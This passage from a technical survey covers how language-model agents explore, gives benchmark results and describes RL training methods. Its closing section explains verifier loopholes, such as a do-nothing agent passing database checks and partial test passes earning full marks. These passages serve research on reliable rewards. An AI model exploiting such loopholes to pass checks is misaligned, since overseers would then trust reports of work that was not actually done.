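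### The experiments of 2024 and 2025

Krishnamurthy and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13B version of Llama 2 choose among five buttons over 100 rounds. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. They counted the runs in which a model never pressed the best button in the second half of the rounds. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 did this in five of ten runs. A greedy algorithm did it in 48% of runs and the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm in 2%.

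Adding randomness did not solve the problem. At temperature 1, GPT-4 still stopped pressing the best button in four of ten runs. When it instead output a probability for each button and a program sampled from them, it kept pressing the best button in every run, but it also kept pressing the bad ones. Its least-used button received 41% of the presses it would have had under an equal split, compared with 18% under UCB.

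The only combination that worked was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a running average for each button and a firm instruction to reason step by step. In 40 runs of 200 rounds, this agent gave up on the best button 3% of the time. It did so 12% of the time when it was given the raw list of past results instead of the averages.

A year later, *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's open Gemma 2 models on ten buttons for 50 rounds. On average, the 2B model tried four buttons, and the 9B and 27B models tried 6.5. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of the buttons. The 2B model also tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its history, even if its rewards were low. The 27B model mostly didn't do this, but it still favoured the best button it had seen so far.

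The 27B model explored poorly even when prompted to use a better method. Schmied and colleagues asked it to write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and act on them. Its reasoning identified the right button 87% of the time, but in those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In another 58%, it pressed the button with the highest score among those it had already tried. When the researchers had every button tried once at the start, the model came close to UCB's performance, so it could use information well but failed to gather it on its own.

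### Settling too early

Choi et al. framed the bandit problem as delegation. In each of 50 rounds, a model passed an arithmetic question to one of two simulated colleagues, who answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. The prompt included both colleagues' records and a reminder that a colleague with very few attempts might need more testing. Over 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one colleague within a few rounds, often the less accurate one, and keep choosing that colleague.

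Picking the wrong colleague is partly bad luck in this test. Even after 25 questions each, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates is 14 percentage points, more than the true difference of 10. Staying with the worse colleague for all 50 rounds yields only five fewer correct answers on average than staying with the better one. The models' mistake was to stop testing after a handful of results, too few to tell who was better.

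A second version, with success rates of 60% and 40%, is harder. In 50% of runs, Qwen2.5-7B chose the worse colleague in most of the last ten rounds, which is no better than picking one at random at the start and never switching. GPT-5 also stuck mostly to one colleague when it was in a team of four models answering difficult science questions, consulting Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions.

Early commitment also hurts when the options are too numerous to list. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, gave models 36 to 60 queries to find the best solution to each of three problems:

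- In HillSearch, the model looks for the highest point of an unknown curve with seven low hills and one narrow peak at least four times as high.
- In TreeSearch, it uncovers a tree node by node. Some branches start with high rewards and then stall, while others start low and end high.
- In MaxSatSearch, it sets 15 true-or-false variables, and two thirds of the score depends on getting four particular ones right at the same time.

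The researchers also wrote a simple strategy for each problem in a few lines of code. The one for HillSearch uses 80% of its queries on points across the whole range and the rest near the best point found. The table shows the average score with 48 queries, where 1 is the maximum.

| Agent | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
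| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Scripted strategy | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

None of the ten model settings in the study beat the scripts, and more reasoning made GPT-5 mini worse. In one failed HillSearch run, Qwen2.5-7B spread out its first six queries and put the other 42 near hills it had already found. In MaxSatSearch, it changed only a few variables at a time. The script for that task starts with 24 random assignments, which together have a 79% chance of including at least one with all four important variables right.

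The scripts have an advantage because their fixed settings suit these problems. Spreading out 80% of the queries would be wasteful on a curve with one broad hill. But GPT-5's weakness on TreeSearch also shows up without the scripts. When the researchers split the 48 queries into four separate runs of 12 and kept the best result, its TreeSearch score rose from 0.63 to 0.94, though its other two scores barely changed. A single run could have made the same 48 queries, so GPT-5 must have been using its long run badly.

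### Measuring again or trying something new

A query in HillSearch always returns the true value, so there is no reason to repeat it. Laboratory measurements are noisy, so a high reading may reflect a good candidate or just luck. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) simulates a protein laboratory in which an agent can take 60 measurements before nominating one candidate. There are 160,000 candidates, each a string of four letters, and the environment rejects orders for the 93% that do not work. Readings have a random error of about 7%.

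The researchers used two datasets. One is a generated set of values, in which the starting candidate is worth 6.87 and the best is worth 8.76. The other is real data on the protein GB1, with the letters scrambled so that no model could answer from memory. A re-test is a measurement of a candidate the agent has already ordered. The script in the last row tries variants of its current best candidate and re-tests that candidate a fixed number of times per round.

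| Agent | Re-tests, generated values | Value of final pick | Re-tests, GB1 | Value of final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Script | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

On the generated values, another script re-tested 38% of the time and did slightly better than the one in the table, so re-testing roughly 24% to 38% of the time is reasonable there. Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 re-tested far more often than that. They still spent half to nearly all of their measurements on re-tests when the readings were exact, so caution about noise does not explain the difference. On GB1, DeepSeek measured an average of only 2.4 different candidates in a campaign of 60 measurements.

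Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem on the generated values. In 78% of those campaigns, it nominated a candidate it had measured only once. Karim and Keon replayed the campaigns, using the last round to re-test the leading candidates, and recovered about 23% of what the model had lost by nominating the wrong one. By that round, the model had dozens of candidates it had measured only once, too many to re-test with four measurements.

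The final picks on the generated values differ little, and the script had an advantage over the models because the researchers chose its number of re-tests after seeing which worked best. The GB1 results are more informative. There, the three models that re-tested most scored well below the script, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly above it, though that lead is uncertain.

### Prompts and summaries that help

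Some of these failures disappear with very little help. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 13 models search a hidden map for items and activate them in the right order. The agents could see only which neighbouring cells were open. An exploration error is, roughly, a move that brings the agent no closer to anything useful, or goes round in circles, when it should be looking for new cells.

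Across the 13 models, the rate of exploration errors strongly predicted success ($R^2 = 0.947$), while the rate of errors in using known items had almost no relationship to it ($R^2 = 0.006$). The link between exploration errors and success is partly inevitable, because an agent cannot activate items it has not found.

| Help | Test | Model | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence telling the agent to prioritise exploration | Park and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Maps solved | 63% | 80% |
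| Summary of the map and items so far | Park and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Maps solved | 63% | 93% |
| The same summary | Park and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Maps solved | 52% | 89% |
| Six summaries that point out unexplored gaps | JafariRaviz and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HillSearch score | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| UCB formula in the prompt | Choi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Runs that end on the worse colleague | 50% | 23% |
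| UCB scores from a calculator | Choi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Runs that end on the worse colleague | 50% | 0% |

*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2026) also found that tools and summaries substantially improved models that do not reason at length. The calculator result is a little surprising because Gemma, in the earlier experiment, often ignored scores it had worked out correctly. Following two scores supplied by a calculator, one for each option, is probably easier than following ten scores in the model's own long calculation.

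In the protein laboratory, a running summary of each candidate's readings did not help, changing the share of re-tests by at most five percentage points. A list of ten untried candidates cut re-testing sharply in the three models that re-tested most, and raised the GB1 picks of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three units. In a bandit the options are already listed, so a summary is enough to show which one the agent has neglected. But in the laboratory the agent has to think of new candidates itself, and the environment rejects most of them, so a harness that supplies candidates does part of the exploring.

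### Frontier models and realistic work

Stronger models need less help. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all of Park and colleagues' maps with the basic prompt. The largest change came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, where the player must discover both the rules and the goal. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve every game, while frontier models scored below 1% in March 2026. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, and describes runs in which the models settled on a wrong idea and could not abandon it.

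By September, GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved the benchmark. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% at maximum effort when it could carry only its own notes between turns, and 98.6% when the harness also preserved its hidden reasoning. In the second setting, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. Harnesses had already made a large difference for other models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a July score of 100% for Tycho, an agent that tries to disprove its model of a game before planning with it, but only on the public demonstration games.

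Choi and colleagues call insufficient exploration a fundamental and structural limitation of current language-model agents. Astra's results on the ARC games are hard to reconcile with that claim, but those games have fixed goals and are deterministic, so an agent never has to work out whether a result was luck. The newest model tested in noisy environments is GPT-6.1 Sol, and its results were mixed. It is still unclear whether the best current agents divide their budget well when results are noisy.

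Krishnamurthy and colleagues argue that an agent has to handle bandits before it can handle harder problems. But these tests are harder for a language model than ordinary work in several ways. The options usually have no meaning, so the model can't use what it knows. When Park and colleagues named the items on their maps after steps in cooking pasta, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%, though Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed at 25%. Karim and Keon's agents had no tools, whereas an agent with a command line could write the UCB rule as a short program. Commands also tend to give the same output each time they are run, so a terminal agent seldom has to average out noise.

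Bandits are easier than ordinary work in one important way, because they list every option. In the log-counting task, nothing in the output of `grep` suggests that another option exists. HillSearch, the protein laboratory and ARC-AGI-3 come closer to this difficulty, so a low score on them is stronger evidence of trouble in real tasks than a low score on a bandit. Even the bandit results are a concern for the small open models used in most agent-training experiments, since Qwen2.5-7B did no better than chance with two options and a written reminder to test both.

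## Training agents to explore

Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on random sampling to produce successes, which may be enough for tasks the agent occasionally solves by luck. For harder tasks, researchers have changed how the agent produces its attempts, what earns a reward, or how many attempts are scored together. How much these changes matter depends on what reinforcement learning can add to a model, which researchers dispute.

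### The argument that training only sharpens

If no attempt at the log-counting task uses `zgrep`, the agent learns nothing from the reward. Reinforcement learning can then only make the agent repeat more often what it already does sometimes. On this view, training raises pass@1 but not pass@k at large k.

The best-known source for this argument is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their starting models with one attempt per task (k = 1), but the starting models solved more tasks when k was large. The starting models could also already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did add new lines of reasoning.

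A starting model can outperform its trained version when both get many attempts at each task. Suppose the starting model solves one task 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 48%, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 51% because the trained model has nearly stopped solving the second task.

A group of attempts gives no signal if they all fail, but the agent may still succeed occasionally over a long training run. If it solves a task once in 1,000 attempts on average, a group of 16 has about a 1.6% chance of containing a success, but 100 groups have about an 80% chance. Under GRPO, one success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of +3.87. Practice on other tasks can also help, because the agent uses the same weights for every task. An agent that learns to check file formats in an easier task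 may then do so with the logs.

The survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the starting model's limits as "largely unbreached". It attributes this to sparse rewards, the huge number of possible actions and agents training only on their own attempts.

### What happens with agents

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions with a search tool. They trained one copy with GRPO on 200 questions and another with supervised fine-tuning on expert trajectories for the same questions. The main test used 100 "bridge" questions, where the agent needs the result of one search to choose the next. For example, the agent must find out who directed a film before it can look up the director's nationality.

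In 64 attempts per question, the starting model solved 77 questions at least once, the GRPO model 81 and the imitation-trained model 73. Compared with the starting model, the GRPO model gained five questions and lost one, while the imitation-trained model gained three and lost seven. On a single attempt, the GRPO model did slightly worse than the starting model (33.5% compared with 36.3%), but it moved ahead at around four attempts. The sharpening argument predicts the opposite pattern, with the GRPO model ahead on a single attempt and behind over many.

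These counts are so small that a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time if training made no difference. A second set of 100 questions, which needed two unrelated searches, also produced five gains and one loss. Together the two sets split ten to two, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The evidence for a difference between the two training methods is at least as strong, since the GRPO-trained model solved nine bridge questions that the imitation-trained model did not, and the reverse happened once.

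Zhai and colleagues found that imitation narrowed the agent's behaviour. In 64 attempts at a bridge question, the imitation-trained model produced an average of 15 different sequences of searches, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 for the GRPO model. This does not necessarily contradict Yue and colleagues' finding that learning from a stronger model adds abilities, because Zhai and colleagues built their expert trajectories from the dataset's annotations.

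Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, that agents trained with GRPO continued to outperform their starting models as k grew. The study used 4B- and 8B-parameter Qwen3 models on Frozen Lake, programming, database queries and function calls.

The length of the tasks may explain this. Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row. If the starting model makes each one correctly 60% of the time, it succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises that rate to 90%, the model succeeds about once in eight attempts, even though the starting model could already make each of the choices.

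Zhu and colleagues found evidence suggesting that much of the improvement comes from recovering after mistakes. When they put the 4B model in the same situations before and after training, the trained version chose the better action in only 42.8% of cases on Frozen Lake and 46.8% in programming. Right after a deliberately inserted mistake, those figures were 65.7% and 67.3%. The trained model completed 51.3% of Frozen Lake games when continuing from such a mistake, compared with 38.6% for the starting model.

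The dispute is partly about terminology. Zhai and colleagues define an agent's capability boundary as the set of tasks it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this covers almost every solvable task, because a language model normally gives every string of text some probability, however small. In practice, a test with 64 attempts separates tasks with a success rate well above 1% from those well below it. Zhai and colleagues attribute their gains to a shift of probability among strategies the starting model already had. Such a shift can still let an agent regularly solve a task that it previously solved too rarely for a user to ever see it succeed.

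### Strategy-Guided Exploration

Sampling more randomly does not necessarily produce more varied results. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AndroidWorld, in which a 3B model has to save a note as a `.txt` file. The app has a dropdown menu for setting the extension, but in 16 samples the model tapped slightly different points on the file name and never tapped the menu.

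Their method, Strategy-Guided Exploration (SGE), varies a written plan instead of the individual action. It changes how the agent generates its attempts during GRPO training:

1. Before each action, the agent writes a short strategy describing what to do next.
2. The program samples the strategy at a high temperature, usually 1.2, and the rest of the output at about 0.7. The plans therefore differ widely, while the agent carries out each one carefully.
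3. With a probability of 25%, the prompt includes a failed strategy from an earlier attempt at the same task, and the agent has to propose a different one. Some of the other prompts include a successful strategy as inspiration.

GRPO then reinforces attempts according to its ordinary reward. In the file-name example, different plans led the model to tap different parts of the dialogue box, including the menu.

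The programming experiment used 606 hard problems and a 4B Qwen3 model, which could revise its program once after seeing the test results. Before training, the model solved 69% of the problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. The best competing method reached an average success rate of 64%, and SGE reached 73%. The SGE agent must therefore have learned to solve at least two dozen problems that the starting model failed in all 2,048 attempts.

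But a problem that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts has an 81% chance of going unsolved in 2,048 attempts. Szot and colleagues increased k until doubling it no longer changed the result, which makes it unlikely that many unsolved problems have success rates only slightly too low to detect. Training also gives the agent many chances to find a rare solution, with roughly 1,700 attempts per problem over 1,000 updates of 1,024 attempts each.

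The 69% also depends on how the researchers sampled the starting model. Even without training, using a higher temperature for the strategy than for the code increased pass@16, so the starting model might have found some of the "new" solutions with a different sampling method. The comparison with GRPO is more informative, because both methods used the same model, the same reward and a prompt asking for a strategy. The next table gives success rates in percent on tasks not used in training.

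| Environment | Model | Before training | GRPO | SGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3-4B | 13.5 | 22.0 | 29.2 |
| AndroidWorld | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16.7 | 21.9 | 36.7 |
| Rearranging objects in a simulated home | Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 46.0 | 60.8 |
| AppWorld, easy tasks | Qwen3-8B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 66.6 |

On the training tasks, SGE's pass@1 exceeded the starting model's highest pass@k in programming and in the simulated home, but not in AndroidWorld or AppWorld. In those two environments, SGE still solved more tasks than the starting model when both had many attempts.

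In Szot and colleagues' experiments, GRPO alone never got past the starting model's ceiling, unlike in those of Zhai and Zhu. One likely reason is that they sampled the starting model far more often, at least in programming. Their programming attempts also lasted only two steps, so they were more like the single-answer tasks of Yue and colleagues than a long search.

SGE needs a model that can generate different plans and carry them out. In a test on especially hard programming problems, it helped 4B and 8B models but hardly helped a 0.6B model, whose success rate stayed near zero. Including failed strategies in the prompt helped more than including successful ones.

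### Rewarding the agent for what it discovers

Another approach is to pay for exploration directly. *Look Before You Leap* uses Exploration Checkpoint Coverage (ECC) as a reward. For a list of $M$ checkpoints $c_1, \ldots, c_M$, the reward for an exploratory attempt $\tau$ is

$$\text{ECC}(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[c_i \in \tau],$$

where the indicator is 1 if the agent came across checkpoint $c_i$ and 0 otherwise. For the server logs, a list might contain the seven files, the format of each file and the presence of `zgrep`. An agent that lists the folder and runs `file` on two logs would cover 9 of 15 checkpoints and earn 0.6, without having counted a single error.

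The researchers first let agents explore ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextCraft for up to 100 steps without a task. Claude Opus 4.5 covered an average of 89.5% of the checkpoints, GPT-4.1 covered 49.3% and Qwen3-4B covered 28.5%. Ordinary GRPO training on tasks reduced Qwen3-4B's coverage to 18.8% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 22.2% to 12.6%.

It is less clear that GRPO damaged the ability to explore. For Qwen3-4B, coverage fell only from 35.5% to 32.8% in ALFWorld. Most of the loss came from ScienceWorld and TextCraft, where the trained agent also stopped much earlier. In one published example, a task-trained agent looked at a bedroom and immediately typed `done`. Such an agent may simply have learned to stop when it has no task.

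To train both skills, the researchers used five task attempts for every exploration attempt, rewarding task attempts for success and exploration attempts for coverage. They also tested Explore-then-Act, in which the agent explores without a task, summarises what it found and then receives the task with the summary in its prompt. The table shows average success rates over the three environments, in percent.

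| Model | Reward during training | Straight to the task | Explore-then-Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No training | 24.9 | 24.2 |
| | Success only | 68.4 | 67.4 |
| | Coverage only | 39.0 | 43.1 |
| | Both | 70.9 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | No training | 23.4 | 21.2 |
| | Success only | 73.9 | 73.5 |
| | Coverage only | 48.7 | 52.1 |
| | Both | 77.2 | 79.5 |

Agents rewarded only for coverage became much better at completing tasks, even though they were never rewarded for completing them. Adding coverage to the task reward improved performance by a further 2.5 to 3.3 points, even when the agent went straight to the task. These agents also got stuck less often when they failed. In their failed attempts, 24.9% of actions were repeats, compared with 63.4% for agents trained on success alone.

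The main objection is that checkpoints rely on the designer's knowledge. The researchers extracted them from the environments' internal data, including every accessible room, important objects and the actions that work on them, and then filtered the list for relevance. This still counts as learning without expert trajectories because the agent sees no expert actions, but it is rewarded for finding things already identified as relevant. In the log-counting task, for example, a designer would have to know that the agent overlooks file formats to add them to the list for that reason. A live website has no such list, although an agent trained in simulated environments could be useful there if its habit of exploring carried over. The researchers tested this only partly, since they moved objects and changed rules within ALFWorld rather than switching to a new environment.

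### LaMer: one attempt prepares the next

Ordinary training gives an attempt no credit for information that helps a later attempt. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, change this with LaMer, a form of meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how to learn within a new task. The agent gets up to three consecutive attempts at the same task. After each failure it writes a reflection, and its next prompt contains the reflection and the earlier attempts. An action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ receives the return

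$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)},$$

where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the discounted reward from that step to the end of the same attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the whole discounted reward of a later attempt $m$, and $N$ is the maximum number of attempts, numbered from zero. The discount $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, normally 0.6, determines how much later attempts count.

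Suppose an agent has two attempts at a task. It can guess, which works 40% of the time and teaches it nothing, or spend the first attempt exploring and then succeed 90% of the time on the second. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores only the first attempt, so guessing is worth 0.4 and exploring is worth 0. If success on the second attempt also counts, discounted by $\gamma_{\text{traj}} = 0.6$, then guessing, and guessing again after a failure, is worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.544. Exploring is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the two are almost equal. With a discount of 0.9, exploring is better, at 0.81 compared with 0.616.

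Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with LaMer and compared LaMer with GiGPO, a version of GRPO that also compares actions taken in the same situation. Both methods used 24 attempts per task for each update. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts.

| Environment | GiGPO | LaMer |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 / 43.6 / 44.1 | 42.4 / 52.0 / 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 / 54.9 / 55.1 | 44.1 / 66.4 / 74.4 |
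| WebShop | 73.4 / 74.6 / 75.2 | 67.8 / 84.4 / 89.1 |

In Minesweeper and WebShop, LaMer slightly lowered the success rate on the first attempt but raised it much more on the next two, as expected if the agent uses its first attempt to gather information. Minesweeper suits this approach particularly well because every attempt restarts from the same position, so a mine that ended the first attempt should still be there in the second.

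In Sokoban, by contrast, the player can see the whole grid from the start, so the gain probably comes from learning to correct a bad plan rather than from discovering anything hidden. Reflections were important for this. The agent solved 56.4% of the puzzles within three attempts when its memory contained only reflections, compared with 34.8% when it contained only earlier attempts.

LaMer is therefore useful when an agent can fail safely and try again. When the agent had only one attempt, ordinary training worked better in two of the three environments.

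### EMPO2: exploring with notes, then acting without them

*Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical failure in ScienceWorld. Under GRPO, an agent told to turn on a red light bulb kept trying to examine the bulb, although there was none in the room, instead of searching the other rooms.

The EMPO2 method lets the agent write a tip after each attempt, for example that it focused on the red bulb without turning it on and is now in the hallway. In some later attempts, the prompt includes up to ten relevant tips. Training combines three kinds of update.

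| Tips in the prompt during the attempt | Tips in the prompt during the update | What the agent practises |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Acting without tips |
| Yes | Yes | Using tips |
| Yes | No | Doing without tips what it did with them |

The last kind is off-policy: the agent learns from actions chosen under conditions that differ from those in the update. It resembles the internalisation step in Experiential Reinforcement Learning, but it weights each action by its advantage, so it also makes actions from poor attempts less likely.

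Off-policy updates can destabilize training when an action was likely with the tips but very unlikely without them. EMPO2 therefore excludes tokens whose probability without tips is below a threshold. This keeps training stable but limits what the agent can learn from its tips, because the update skips the tokens the agent was least likely to produce without them.

EMPO2 also adds a reward for novelty. A new situation earns $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of similar situations in memory, so the reward shrinks as the agent returns to familiar places. This reward doesn't require a prepared list of checkpoints, but it is a cruder guide because an unfamiliar room earns it whether or not the room contains anything useful. Zhai and colleagues tried a related bonus for retrieving a new combination of pages. On the bridge questions, that version gained four questions and lost three, which was worse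 than GRPO without the bonus.

With Qwen2.5-7B, EMPO2 raised the average score on 19 kinds of ScienceWorld task from 33.2 under GRPO to 75.9, on a scale from −100 to 100. In one electrical task, the score rose from 15.1 to 94.3. On WebShop, EMPO2 had a success rate of 76.9%, compared with 66.1% for GRPO and 75.2% for the best version of GiGPO. The lead over GiGPO is smaller than the variation between training runs. The model received no tips in any of these tests, so the improvement was in its weights.

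Liu, Kim and colleagues found that removing either kind of update that used tips made learning worse in the two ScienceWorld tasks where they tested this. The results do not settle the dispute over the starting model's limits, because average scores don't show whether that model would have solved the same tasks with enough attempts.

### When reasoning narrows the choice of actions

Most agents write reasoning before they act. In *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found that this can reduce the variety of an agent's actions during training, an effect they call exploration contraction. They measured entropy only over the action tokens, because many different lines of reasoning can end in the same command. In ALFWorld, a 1.5B model's action entropy was generally lower when it reasoned first.

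The entropy measurement alone is not conclusive. Suppose an agent's reasoning chooses the left door in half of its attempts and the right door in the other half. Once the reasoning is written, the action is certain, so its entropy is zero, but the agent still tries both doors equally often. The effect on success is therefore more important. The table gives success rates in percent for Qwen2.5 models trained with and without reasoning.

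| Model and method | ALFWorld: with reasoning | Without | WebShop: with reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 72.8 | 83.6 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| 1.5B, PPO | 64.6 | 61.4 | 51.5 | 49.6 |
| 7B, GRPO | 77.6 | 86.8 | 66.1 | 72.9 |
| 7B, PPO | 80.4 | 82.3 | 68.7 | 67.4 |

Leaving out the reasoning helped in all four GRPO comparisons but in only one of the four PPO comparisons. It hurt models that had not been trained with reinforcement learning. GPT-4o's score on ALFWorld, for example, fell from 45.0% to 22.7%. Reasoning seems to help a model use what it knows, but sometimes to limit what it tries during training.

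Zhang and Zhang's remedy, Act-before-Reasoning (ActRe), first trains the agent to choose an action and explain it afterwards, with a higher temperature for the tokens that decide between actions. The agent then returns to reasoning before acting. On ALFWorld, ActRe reached 83% with the 1.5B model and 86% with the 7B model, compared with 73% and 78% for ordinary GRPO. But GRPO without any reasoning had done just as well in the earlier comparison, at 83.6% and 86.8%. ActRe's advantage over that version is that the final agent still reasons before it acts.

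SGE appears to contradict this finding, because it makes the agent write more before acting and still increases exploration. The difference is where the randomness enters. Varying the plan, as SGE does, or the action, as ActRe does, makes the agent attempt different things. Raising the temperature of the whole output worked less well in both studies. Training the agent to predict observations during fine-tuning, as ActObs does, can also preserve variety.

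### What exploration costs

Every method here uses extra computation or extra steps. SGE writes a strategy before every action, which Szot and colleagues consider a problem where users need quick responses. LaMer took about twice as long to train as ordinary reinforcement learning because consecutive attempts cannot run in parallel. Explore-then-Act explores before the task begins, and too little exploration can be worse than none. In ALFWorld, a summary from only ten steps of exploration lowered the success rate of the agent that used it.

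A tight limit on turns can cancel the benefits of training, even without a special exploration method. Zhu and colleagues tested their agents with a quarter of the full turn limit and with all of it. They also trained agents with BudgetMix, which sets a random limit between 10% and 100% of the full one for each group of attempts and tells the agent how many turns remain. An attempt that runs out of turns earns no reward. The table shows the 4B model's pass@8 in percent, first with a quarter of the turns and then with all of them.

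| Environment | Full number of turns | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 70 | 30.3 / 61.6 | 28.7 / 72.4 | 37.6 / 73.5 |
| Programming | 10 | 34.0 / 48.3 | 29.2 / 59.0 | 38.1 / 61.2 |
| Function calls | 24 | 3.0 / 26.4 | 2.5 / 30.2 | 8.5 / 30.8 |
| Database queries | 10 | 23.1 / 33.5 | 23.1 / 46.0 | 28.9 / 47.5 |

Models trained with ordinary GRPO did no better than the untrained model in any of the four environments when they had few turns. Those trained with BudgetMix did better in all four, and did no worse when they had all their turns. An agent can therefore learn to adjust to the number of turns it has, instead of always relying on a chance to correct itself later.

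Some mistakes cannot be undone, however many turns the agent has left. Zhu and colleagues give the examples of financial transactions and database changes, where an agent that recovers well from errors may still do damage with its first one. In training, a container that resets after every attempt makes risky actions harmless. The agent doesn't automatically learn that the same command is dangerous on a real server, so a developer who rewards exploration also has to restrict what the agent may try once it is deployed.

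## Where rewards come from and what makes them reliable

Exploration makes an agent's attempts more varied, and training reinforces those that earn a reward. If the verifier accepts failures or rejects successes, the agent learns from those errors. Recent audits found faulty verifiers in nearly every agent benchmark they examined, and one well-known model judge accepted about half of the failed attempts in two tests.

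### From a goal to a number

Several steps separate what a designer wants from the number used in training, and each can lose something.

| Step | In the log-counting task | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's goal | Find out how many errors the server had each day | The designer may not have thought it through |
| Written task | "Count the error lines in each log and write the counts to a file" | One error may fill several lines |
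| Verifier | Hidden tests that compare seven rows with the correct counts | The tests may require a header row that the task never mentions |
| Number used in training | 1 if every test passes, otherwise 0 | Six correct rows earn no more than none |

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team at Alibaba checks separately whether an instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. Their training tasks come from real code changes, where the people involved often knew more than they wrote down. Some instructions referred to private Slack discussions, and some tests required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake.

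Turning test results into a number can also introduce errors. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes coding tasks in which some criteria required 90% of test cases to pass. With 13 cases, 12 were enough for full marks, so a circuit with a proven fault passed. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which asks agents to speed up existing code, multiplies a 1 or 0 for correctness by a 1 or 0 for speed. Fast code with wrong outputs therefore scores 0, whereas adding the two scores would give it half marks.

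### What each source of reward can check

| Source | What it checks | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | Files, records or settings after the attempt | Damage elsewhere, and how the agent got there | Writing a check for every task |
| Unit tests | A program's behaviour on chosen inputs | Faults on other inputs | Writing the tests and running them |
| Answer matching | Whether the answer equals a stored one | Correct answers in another form | Collecting correct answers |
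| Model judge | The transcript, screenshots or final page | Effects that these don't show | Model calls for every attempt |
| Rubric | A list of criteria, usually scored by a model | Requirements missing from the list | Writing the list, plus model calls |
| Learned reward model | Patterns learned from labelled attempts | Faults unlike those in its training data | Labels and training, then little per attempt |

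Checking the final state suits tasks that ask for a specific change. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested official verifiers, including those for 146 customer-service tasks in τ²-bench, by giving them deliberately faulty solutions. In 24 of these tasks, the correct response leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes the database check, which is the only check in 23 of them. In another 33 tasks, the verifier accepted on average 47% of solutions with a missing step or a slightly wrong value.

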